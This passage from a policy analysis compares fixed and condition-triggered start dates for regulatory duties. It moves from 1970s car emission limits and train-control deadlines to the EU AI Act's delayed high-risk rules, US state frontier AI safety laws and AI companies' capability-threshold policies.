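The statute limited each suspension to one year. After the Arab oil embargo, Congress passed the *Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974*, which kept the interim limits for another year and allowed one more suspension, for 1977 models. By early 1975, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record, EPA officials felt they had to weigh clean air against a weak economy and high fuel prices. Ruckelshaus's successor, Russell Train, granted the suspension in March. He also had a new worry that converters might emit sulphuric acid.

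Congress adjusted the car standards in 1977, which the Congressional Research Service (2020) lists among the main changes to the Act that year. The original hydrocarbon limit now applied from 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981, six years late, with some waivers. Congress permanently loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

The delay was only partial, because carmakers still had to meet interim limits. The national interim limits for 1975 allowed a new car to emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, about 83% less than the 8.7 grams emitted by an uncontrolled car. Without the threat of the stricter standard, carmakers would probably have taken longer to make that cut.

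### Train control

Positive train control stops a train automatically if its driver is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch set the wrong way. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose driver had been texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks, Congress required railroads to have the system working by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. The law did not allow the deadline to be suspended, so only Congress could change the date, by amending the law.

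The railroads had reason to be slow, since the Federal Railroad Administration had itself estimated that the system would cost about twenty times as much as the accidents it prevented. The work was also difficult because different companies' equipment had to work together on shared track. In 2013 federal communications officials stopped the railroads from building radio antennas for about a year because of reviews meant to protect historic and tribal sites. In the summer of 2015 the large freight railroads expected to have equipped only 39% of their locomotives and trained 34% of the necessary staff by the deadline.

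That autumn several of them, including BNSF and Union Pacific, told Congress that they would stop carrying passengers and chemicals such as chlorine on the affected lines rather than break the law. Some commuter lines warned that they would have to close. Congress gave in, even though a speeding Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia that May on a curve without a working system, killing eight people. On 29 October, two months before the deadline, President Obama signed an extension to the end of 2018.

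A railroad could have up to two more years after that if it had installed all the equipment, obtained its radio frequencies and trained its staff. A major railroad also had to be running the system, at least as a demonstration, on most of the required network. The Secretary of Transportation had to approve any application that qualified. Congress had in effect written a second trigger into the deadline, this time for more delay, with conditions that an inspector could check by counting.

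| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| End of 2015, the original deadline | Most railroads unfinished |
| End of 2016 | Working on 16% of required freight route miles |
| End of 2018, the extended deadline | Working on about 83% of required freight route miles; four railroads fully finished |
| 29 December 2020 | Working on all 57,536 required route miles |

The conditions may have made the railroads work faster, which would explain the jump between 2016 and 2018. The jump could also have a simpler explanation, since a company that has spent years installing equipment can switch much of it on at about the same time. Either way, the extension did harm. In December 2017 an Amtrak train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit, and three passengers died. Federal investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident.

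### Why the dates moved

In both cases the government's penalty was too severe to use. Leventhal wrote that the EPA's authority to shut down the car industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one American job in seven depended on the industry. Congress could not let commuter trains stop either. A firm that knows this has less to fear from being late, provided that its competitors are late too. A company is worst off if it pays to comply on time and the deadline is then postponed, as might have happened to Ford in 1975. So it can make sense for a firm to ask for an extension even if it could comply, and officials will struggle to tell such a firm from one that is having real difficulty. GM's test results and the railroads' missing antennas show that some of the difficulty was real.

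The threat might be more credible for frontier AI. If developers had to pass an audit before releasing a new model, a late developer would have to delay the release, but its customers could keep using the old model. A duty that also covered models already in use would be much harder to enforce, because hospitals and banks might depend on them. Legislators could also make extensions less attractive by charging for them, or by granting them only to individual firms that had met countable milestones, as Congress did with the railroads. An interim duty would also help. The EPA got most of the reduction it wanted in 1975 because interim limits replaced the old ones during the suspension.

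The fixed dates did better than the triggers in the previous cases. Official inaction had kept drug imports from starting, but here it would have let the duties start. Someone had to ask for each delay in public and give reasons, and the carmakers had to hand over their test results. The comparison is somewhat unfair to triggers, though, because Congress had grounds to think that both technologies were within reach. Suppliers were already building catalysts in the 1960s, and Amtrak had run a form of train control on its northeastern lines since 2000. Legislatures are more likely to choose a trigger when they doubt that a technology is possible, and some of those duties would have started late under any design.

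Fixed dates may also work better than these two examples suggest, because deadlines that firms meet on time produce few lawsuits or hearings to study. Catalytic converters needed petrol with almost no lead, so the EPA ordered oil companies to make it generally available by 1 July 1974. They did, in time for the 1975 models, but that deadline is far less famous than the one the carmakers missed. Postponements leave a much longer record, and the EU's delay of its AI rules is already producing one. An estimate of how often fixed dates slip would have to start from a list of all such deadlines, including the uneventful ones.

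## The EU AI Act: a start date tied to technical standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 set fixed dates for its rules on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025, nine months before the first of those dates, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a trigger instead: the rules would start once the Commission decided that technical standards and other aids to compliance were ready. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have to agree on EU laws. They rejected the trigger and chose later fixed dates. The Commission's proposal is the closest precedent for a contingent AI duty, although its condition concerned companies' readiness to comply and not the danger of any model.

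### Why the standards were late

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules set to apply in stages. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk rules were to follow in two groups. Rules for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, education, biometrics and border control, were due on 2 August 2026. Rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, were due a year later.

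Providers of these systems must manage the quality of their data, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. A harmonised standard turns these broad duties into procedures an engineer can follow, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. According to the law firm MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, their committee indicated that the full set might not be available before December 2026, four months after the first high-risk rules were due. The committee began work a year before the Act's text was final, which probably contributed to the delay.

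A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it has to work out for itself what the law requires and may get it wrong. The lack of assessors is a more serious obstacle. Some high-risk systems need approval from an outside body that a national authority has designated, and many governments had not yet set up those authorities. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and Denmark complained about the delay later that month.

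### The Commission's trigger

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would have delayed the high-risk rules until after a Commission decision "confirming that adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would then have applied to the listed uses after six months and to the regulated products after twelve. Even without a decision, they would have started no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

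Suppose one company sells software that ranks job applicants and another sells a medical scanner whose AI component counts as high-risk. The dates when their duties began would have depended on the Commission as follows.

| Commission's decision | Hiring software | Medical scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Early, on 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Late, on 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
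| None | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The late decision doesn't change the hiring company's date, because six months from July 2027 is after the backstop date, but it does bring the scanner company's date forward by a month. A decision would have had to come before 2 June 2027 to affect listed uses and before 2 August 2027 to affect products.

If the Commission had waited for the full standards, and they had arrived in December 2026, the trigger could have brought the hiring company's date forward by about six months and the scanner company's by about eight. That is a modest gain in protection for the uncertainty the trigger would have caused. But the Commission could have acted sooner, because the proposal did not require it to wait for standards. The supporting measures "may include" standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission itself adopts) and Commission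 guidelines. The clause did not define "adequate", name the standards that had to exist or require the Commission to review the question by a certain date.

The Commission would also have been certifying its own work. It writes the guidelines, and a new standard gives companies a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If the Commission wanted more delay, it could have published slowly and then truthfully reported that the measures were not ready. The backstop dates limited the harm this could do, which is a large improvement on the American drug import law, under which an unwilling certifier could wait forever.

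The condition also did not cover the shortage of national authorities, which the Commission had given as a reason for delay. The Commission's list of supporting measures did not mention authorities or assessors, so it could have certified that the measures were adequate while the scanner company still had nobody to approve its product. California made a similar mistake when it checked the patents on microstamping but not whether anyone could make a compliant pistol.

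### Why Parliament and Council chose fixed dates

By February 2026 the Council's presidency had removed the trigger from its draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper with comments from 21 governments, gives some of the reasons. Germany agreed that companies needed the standards first, but thought the Commission's flexible timetable "risks adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted the criteria for adequacy spelled out. It also wanted national governments to have a stronger say in applying them, since their authorities would have to enforce most of the rules. Ireland and Estonia asked for fixed dates so that companies could plan, and Denmark and Sweden also supported the change.

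Parliament reached the same conclusion. On 18 March, its two lead committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates, to ensure "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament did the same eight days later, voting 569 to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the two institutions made a deal in May, and a Parliament spokesperson gave Out-Law, a legal news service, the same explanation for the fixed dates.

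The fixed dates were the Commission's own backstop dates, so companies were guaranteed the longest delay it had proposed. Under the trigger, the rules would have started by those dates at the latest, and sooner if the decision came early. Companies also got more time to apply the standards. If the standards arrived in December 2026, the hiring company would have about a year to apply them, instead of the six months it would have had under the trigger. The job applicants and patients whom the rules protect lost the chance of an earlier start.

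Austria suggested applying the duties on the original dates but delaying authorities' power to impose penalties. In the meantime, authorities could have given guidance and ordered corrections. This would have kept some pressure on companies during the delay, as the interim emission limits did for American carmakers in 1975. The approach suits the hiring company better than the scanner company, which could not lawfully sell a new product without an assessor's approval, even if no one could fine it.

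The Commission had not published an impact assessment comparing such choices. It called its amendments "technical in nature" and wrote that no policy options could meaningfully be compared. Austria's suggestion and the final law show that it had at least two options to compare.

### What the new law did

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to start. It changed the timetable as follows.

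| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
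| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators allowed much less extra time for the marking rule. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems six months, until February 2027, but the final law gave them four. Belgium, Greece, Spain and others had objected to the longer period because of the harm that deepfakes can do, even though the guidance for this rule was also late. Legislators may have been stricter here partly because the harm from an unmarked fake video is easier to picture than the harm from poorly documented hiring software.

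The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. In a recital, the explanatory part of an EU law, the legislators wrote that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in time, but recitals do not bind anyone by themselves. Estonia had suggested wording under which the Commission "must" provide standards and guidelines before the new deadlines. Denmark had spotted a fault in an earlier draft, which would have postponed the Commission's overdue guidelines on high-risk classification along with companies' duties. The final text excludes the guidelines from the delay.

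If the standards slip again, companies will probably ask for another extension. The EU might have avoided the first extension if the original 2024 Act had included a trigger and backstop dates, because the timetable would have adjusted without a new law. Instead, the EU had to amend the Act in a hurry, and amending a law gives everyone a chance to change other parts of it. This amendment also weakened the duty to train staff in using AI and moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the high-risk rules. Some of the changes, such as the new bans, were good, but a company that had prepared for the 2024 text could not have predicted them.

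### What companies did before the deadlines

In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause the next day, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

The Commission received 513 responses when it asked for evidence on its digital package that autumn. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that several business representatives wanted a new timetable for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for one. Small companies mostly asked for guidance and simpler compliance instead of changes to the law.

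Business groups also disagreed over the trigger:

- SME United, which represents small companies, wanted the start date linked to standards and official guidance.
- Telecoms groups wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place.
- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted fixed dates, and named the two that became law.

Each position makes sense for the companies behind it. A small company without a compliance department relies heavily on published standards, so a fixed date that arrives before the standards do is a serious risk to it. A very large company can write its own procedures and gains more from knowing the date. CCIA got the fixed dates it wanted, but this is weak evidence of its influence because governments with no obvious stake in its members' profits also wanted them.

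Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the delay. Euronews (2025) reported that Agustín Reyna, who heads the consumer organisation BEUC, called the package "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". This seems overstated for the high-risk timetable, because employers, banks and makers of medical devices also benefit from it. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, less than the €222.75 million it expected from ending the duty to train staff.

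Lobbying shows what companies wanted, but not how many had started to prepare. Legal advice from the period suggests that the proposed trigger gave them little reason to stop. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), written for the law firm's clients that December, recommended continuing with high-risk compliance because nobody knew when the Commission would decide or whether the proposal would pass. The advice was sound, although law firms earn money from compliance work. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* pointed out that the original date of August 2026 would still apply if the amendment came too late. A cautious company therefore had to plan for the old date, the backstop date and an unknown date between them.

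The amended Act also gives companies a reason to sell early. The high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market before they start, unless a system's design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. A provider that launches its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The trigger might have given companies only six months' warning of the cut-off, but the fixed date lets them schedule a launch just before it. The exemption will help less with software that developers redesign often.

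An AI audit law could avoid this by applying to every model still on sale after the start date, perhaps with extra time for older ones.

### Designating a model as a systemic risk

The Act still contains one trigger aimed at dangerous capabilities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model can enter this category by crossing the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, considering factors such as its size, benchmark results and number of users.

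The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Unlike the American health panel's grades, an alert creates no duty by itself. The experts therefore don't need the political supervision that the Supreme Court required in *Braidwood*, but the Commission can decline to act on a well-founded alert. The Act also provides for revocation, since a provider can ask for its designated model to be reassessed after six months. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, where a designation would appear.

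A designation affects only the provider of the model concerned, unlike a certificate under the invented audit law. The European approach is easier to justify to companies whose models are harmless, but the Commission must decide on each model separately, and each provider can challenge its own designation.

The compute threshold makes the Commission's discretion less important, since most frontier models probably cross it without anyone having to test them. Designation matters most for a smaller model that is unusually capable. In its reaction to the Omnibus, CCIA called the threshold "outdated" and regretted that the Commission had not raised it. A higher threshold would exempt some harmless models, but it would also mean that more of the dangerous ones were covered only if the Commission chose to designate them.

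### Would the trigger have been lawful?

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend only that law's "non-essential elements". Parliament and Council must decide the essential elements themselves and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice explained that a matter is essential if it calls for political choices between conflicting interests. EU legislators may not delegate an essential element even with detailed guidance, whereas an American court asks mainly whether the legislature gave enough guidance.

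The proposal would probably have passed the essential-elements part of this test. Parliament and Council would already have decided who had to do what, the lead times and the backstop dates by which the rules had to start. The Commission could only have chosen a date within a limited period. Without the backstop dates, the proposal might well have failed, because the Commission could then have kept rules that protect fundamental rights from ever applying, which is plainly a political choice.

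The word "adequate" is the weak point. The Commission would have had to weigh companies' costs against the public's protection to decide whether a set of guidelines was adequate without the standards, and the proposal set out no method for doing so. Germany requested criteria to address this gap but did not argue that the clause was unlawful.

The form of the decision is also doubtful. When the Commission uses a delegated power under the AI Act, for example to change the compute threshold, Parliament or Council can revoke the power at any time. Either can also block a particular measure within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. The proposal called only for "a decision of the Commission", without these controls. The Commission could have argued that it would be reporting a fact rather than supplementing the law, as American presidents did with their tariff proclamations.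 That argument would be stronger if the clause had listed the required standards. Parliament and Council dropped the trigger, so no court will have to decide the question.

Adding the usual controls would have answered the objection about form, but it would have delayed the rules. If the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 December 2026 and the six-month lead time had started only when the period for objections ended, the rules for hiring software would have begun on 1 September 2027. If Parliament had also asked for the extra three months, they would have begun on 1 December 2027, one day before the backstop date.

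## American frontier AI laws: what developers did before the start dates

Like the EU, California, New York and Illinois set fixed start dates for their frontier AI laws. Each state's law imposes safety duties on large developers, and none of those duties depends on an official certifying that a model is dangerous. The laws give officials some smaller powers that resemble a certifier's, such as accepting a federal rule in place of the state's own. California gave developers about three months to prepare, and Illinois has given them about a year and a half to prepare for its most demanding duty. Much of what developers have done in that time continues practices they already had.

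### Thresholds that an agency could reset

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have given an agency the most control, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million. A state agency would have had to reset the computing threshold by January 2027 and every year after that, so that the law kept applying to models with a significant risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each new threshold. If the agency missed the deadline, the old threshold would have stayed in force.

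That fallback was well designed, because developers would still have been covered if officials had delayed. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, so it could not have brought a cheaply trained model like DeepSeek's under the law, however dangerous it proved.

The audit dates were set less carefully. Developers had to hire auditors from January 2026, but the auditors had to follow state regulations that the agency did not need to issue until a year later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes an earlier round of amendments that would have started the audits in 2028.

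### The audits California put off, then dropped

After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. The July draft let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered from 2027, again with the old definition as a fallback. The attorney general could not extend the law to poorer or less advanced developers without new legislation, even if he found them dangerous.

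At a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would not begin until 2030, "to give time for the nascent industry of AI auditors to grow", according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). The committee could instead have used a trigger, with audits starting once an official found that there were enough auditors. A date was probably the better choice, because someone thinking of founding an audit firm could count on having customers in 2030. Under a trigger, enough firms would have had to exist before any developer was required to hire one.

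Legislators had removed the audits from the bill by 5 September. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also removed the attorney general's power over definitions, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The analysis doesn't identify which group wanted each concession.

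This episode counts somewhat against the argument that legislators readily vote for distant duties. The audits would have cost developers almost nothing for four years, yet legislators traded them away in seven weeks. But a duty with a start date is certain to take effect, so opponents might have fought a contingent trigger less hard if they had expected its condition never to be met.

### What officials can still decide

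Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model they release. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but it can only recommend changes. These take effect only if the legislature adopts them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This avoids any dispute over state delegation rules but requires a new vote whenever a number becomes outdated. The law's compute definition is more careful than the "training compute" example in the discussion of tariffs. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the enacted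 law, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the 10²⁶ operations. It does not mention the computing power used to generate training data.

One clause of SB 53 works somewhat like a trigger. The state's Office of Emergency Services can find that the incident-reporting rules in a federal law, regulation or guidance document are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then follow the federal rules instead, and breaking them counts as breaking the state law. The office must withdraw its approval if the federal rules no longer meet that standard. The clause covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework.

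The law's only literal trigger concerns a public computing cluster, CalCompute, rather than safety. The group that is to plan the cluster can begin work "only upon an appropriation" of money, so the legislature itself decides whether the condition is met.

A dangerous capability can also trigger new duties under SB 53, but the developer in effect sets the condition, tests its own model and certifies the result. Its framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it applies safeguards. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one.

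### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes to be made in a second law. The act was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* moved that date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign this amendment until 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Read literally, the original act was in force for eight days, though developers had little reason to worry because both chambers had passed the amendment by 11 March.

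The amendment delayed the act and brought most of its text into line with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside review of developers' safety plans among the original requirements, but the final version omits it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can accept equivalent federal reporting rules, as in California, and can also consider adding its own reporting and publication duties. Adding duties would be ordinary rulemaking, so a developer could challenge them under New York's test for agencies that make policy.

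Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. A developer that becomes large later has 90 days before it needs an auditor. For example, if its annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it counts as large from January 2029 and needs an auditor from the start of April, without any official having to make a finding.

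Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks only whether the developer has a framework that covers the required subjects and whether it follows that framework, so a developer with low standards could pass. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. Since the framework and audit duties start on the same day, the first auditors may have a very short record to examine.

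Illinois also goes further than California in deferring to federal rules. Its emergency management agency "shall" designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent incident reporting and equivalent independent audits. To the extent that a developer complies with the designated federal rules, it satisfies the whole Illinois act.

| Bill | What an official can change | If the official does nothing | Independent audits |
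|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Computing thresholds, with a board's approval | Old thresholds continue | From 2026 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft with committee amendments | Which developers count as large | Old definition continues | From 2030 |
| SB 53 as enacted | Whether federal incident rules can replace the state's | State rules continue | None |
| RAISE Act | The same, and extra reporting duties | State rules continue | None |
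| SB 315 | Whether federal rules can replace the whole act | State rules continue | From 2028 |

In every row, the existing duties stay in place if the official does not act. None of these officials could prevent a duty from starting by refusing to act, the way the health secretaries did with drug imports.

### Preparation that had already begun

Anthropic announced its framework for complying with SB 53 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. The date suggests that the law determined when and in what form this document appeared. But Anthropic had published its first safety policy in September 2023, so the date does not show that the law made the company manage the risks the framework covers. OpenAI published a safety policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May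 2024. In SB 53 itself, the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough.

EU law had also given developers a reason to prepare, because its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, five months before California's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. A developer that revised its framework in late 2025 might therefore have been responding to EU law, California law or its own earlier promises. California's law mainly added that developers had to publish the framework and could be fined for breaking it.

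California's law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and risks from using a model internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a poor framework can still comply, and a framework fails mainly by leaving a subject out. New York's wording is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same subjects, so a short, general framework could satisfy California's law this year but fall short of New York's next year.

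The clearest effects of SB 53 are probably hidden from the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers to the company. It is less obvious that earlier voluntary policies explain these steps, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare what companies did before and after the law.

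Some current models appear to exceed the computing threshold in California's AI safety law, which is 10²⁶ operations. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, plot Epoch AI's estimates of training compute against the threshold, and models such as xAI's Grok 4 fall above it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but also states, apparently wrongly, that no current model meets the threshold, in which case no developer would have had to prepare.

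The developers had an easier deadline than the carmakers of the 1970s. Ford and GM had to invent and mass-produce new technology, whereas a large AI company mostly had to write down what it did and then do it. California's law took effect on time after only three months, but that is weak evidence that short lead times would work for harder duties, and the audits would have tested this better.

### Lobbying and the effort to override the states

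According to Shen and Lim, OpenAI and Meta signalled mild support for SB 53 while warning against a patchwork of state laws, but industry lobby groups stayed opposed. A company can publicly support a bill while its trade association asks for changes, so neither position alone reliably shows what the company wanted. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout, according to Carahsoft, a technology reseller. If so, two of the leading developers accepted audits less than a year after California had dropped them. The promise that federal rules could replace the state's may have made audits easier to accept.

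The industry's larger hope was that the federal government would override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In a December executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted.

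An executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares emergency rules in several places, concludes that overriding the California and New York laws would generally take an act of Congress. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he told reporters that Congress and the President "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois.

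The chance that Congress might cancel a duty before it starts still affects what a sensible company does during the lead time, because early spending could be wasted. This risk hardly matters for publishing a framework, which costs a large developer little. It matters more for an annual audit that begins in 2028. A company that delays hiring auditors until it knows what Congress will do is behaving much like a carmaker that expected a suspension.

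### Colorado's moving date

Colorado's AI Act covers a different subject, discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, but its start date makes it relevant here. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024 with public reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on how, so in a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they apparently replaced it with a narrower law that is due to start in January 2027.

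Colorado's twenty months of lead time were meant to let companies prepare and legislators fix the act, but they also gave opponents two more legislative sessions to weaken it. California's developers and trade groups won their concessions before SB 53 passed, and New York's negotiations ended in an amendment three months after Hochul signed the bill. The industry got changes in all three states, but Colorado companies that prepared early for the 2024 text wasted some of that work, as their European counterparts did when the EU amended its AI Act.

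### Auditors by the end of the year

The federal government has meanwhile asked for auditors sooner than any state. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, published that November.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

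The companies must choose auditors a month before they know the standards. SB 1047 had the same order. Hiring is only the first step, and an auditor can start learning how a company works without the standards. But a company that picks its auditor before it knows the standards may have some influence over what the auditor thinks they should require.

In 2025, California's committee thought the auditing industry needed until 2030. Six companies have now promised to find auditors within about three months of signing the accord. The industry may have grown quickly, or these auditors may do much less than the committee had in mind. The companies can easily keep their promise if nobody has settled what the audits cover.

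The accord will also make Illinois's SB 315 harder to evaluate. If the six companies have auditors in place by January 2028, the accord's earlier deadline would explain the hiring just as well as the law would. A better test of the law will be whether large developers outside the accord also hire auditors, and whether the companies publish the reports, which SB 315 requires within 30 days.

The accord might replace the Illinois audits. If a federal agency published the January standards as guidance, the Illinois agency would have to decide whether they were equivalent to the state's rules. They probably would not qualify while the commitments stay voluntary, because SB 315 accepts only a federal document that "requires" independent audits. If Congress or a federal agency made the commitments binding, a finding of equivalence by the Illinois agency would let every covered developer switch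 to the federal rules. The statute sets no deadline for that finding and does not define "substantially equivalent".

### A court as the certifier

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

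This is a contingent restriction with a judge as the certifier, which has some advantages. A judge is harder for a President to replace than a health panel, the developer gets a hearing before it loses the right to sell its model, and the government cannot use the power to punish a company it dislikes without producing evidence.

The word "imminent" makes the standard hard to meet. Tests can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but not that anyone is about to try. A government lawyer with excellent test results might still lose, because the developer could answer that no attack was under way. By the time the lawyer had evidence of a plot, the model could have been on sale for months, and if the developer had released its weights, an order against the developer would not recover the copies. The standard resembles "no additional risk" in the drug import law, which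 also requires impossible proof, except that here the lack of proof would keep a product on the market instead of off it.

Congress could leave the decision with a judge but change what the government has to prove. It might let a court block a release for a short period once a specified test shows a dangerous capability, and require proof of serious and likely harm only for a longer ban. If the test was wrong, the developer would lose some weeks of sales. That loss is smaller and easier to measure than the harm the public would suffer if the government had to wait until an attack was imminent.

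## Capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies

If a law starts a duty when a model becomes dangerous, someone has to be able to tell when that happens. AI companies have been trying to do this since September 2023, when Anthropic published a policy of if-then commitments, under which it would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated similar frameworks in 2025. Three American states have passed laws requiring such documents, but each company still sets its own thresholds. The companies' decisions are the best evidence so far on whether anyone can certify a dangerous capability.

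### How a company trigger works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, handled the risk of weapons in four steps:

1. The threshold was a model's ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Staff tested new models for signs that they were near the threshold.
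3. The chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, decided whether the results put a model safely below it.
4. If they did not, the company had to apply its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards.

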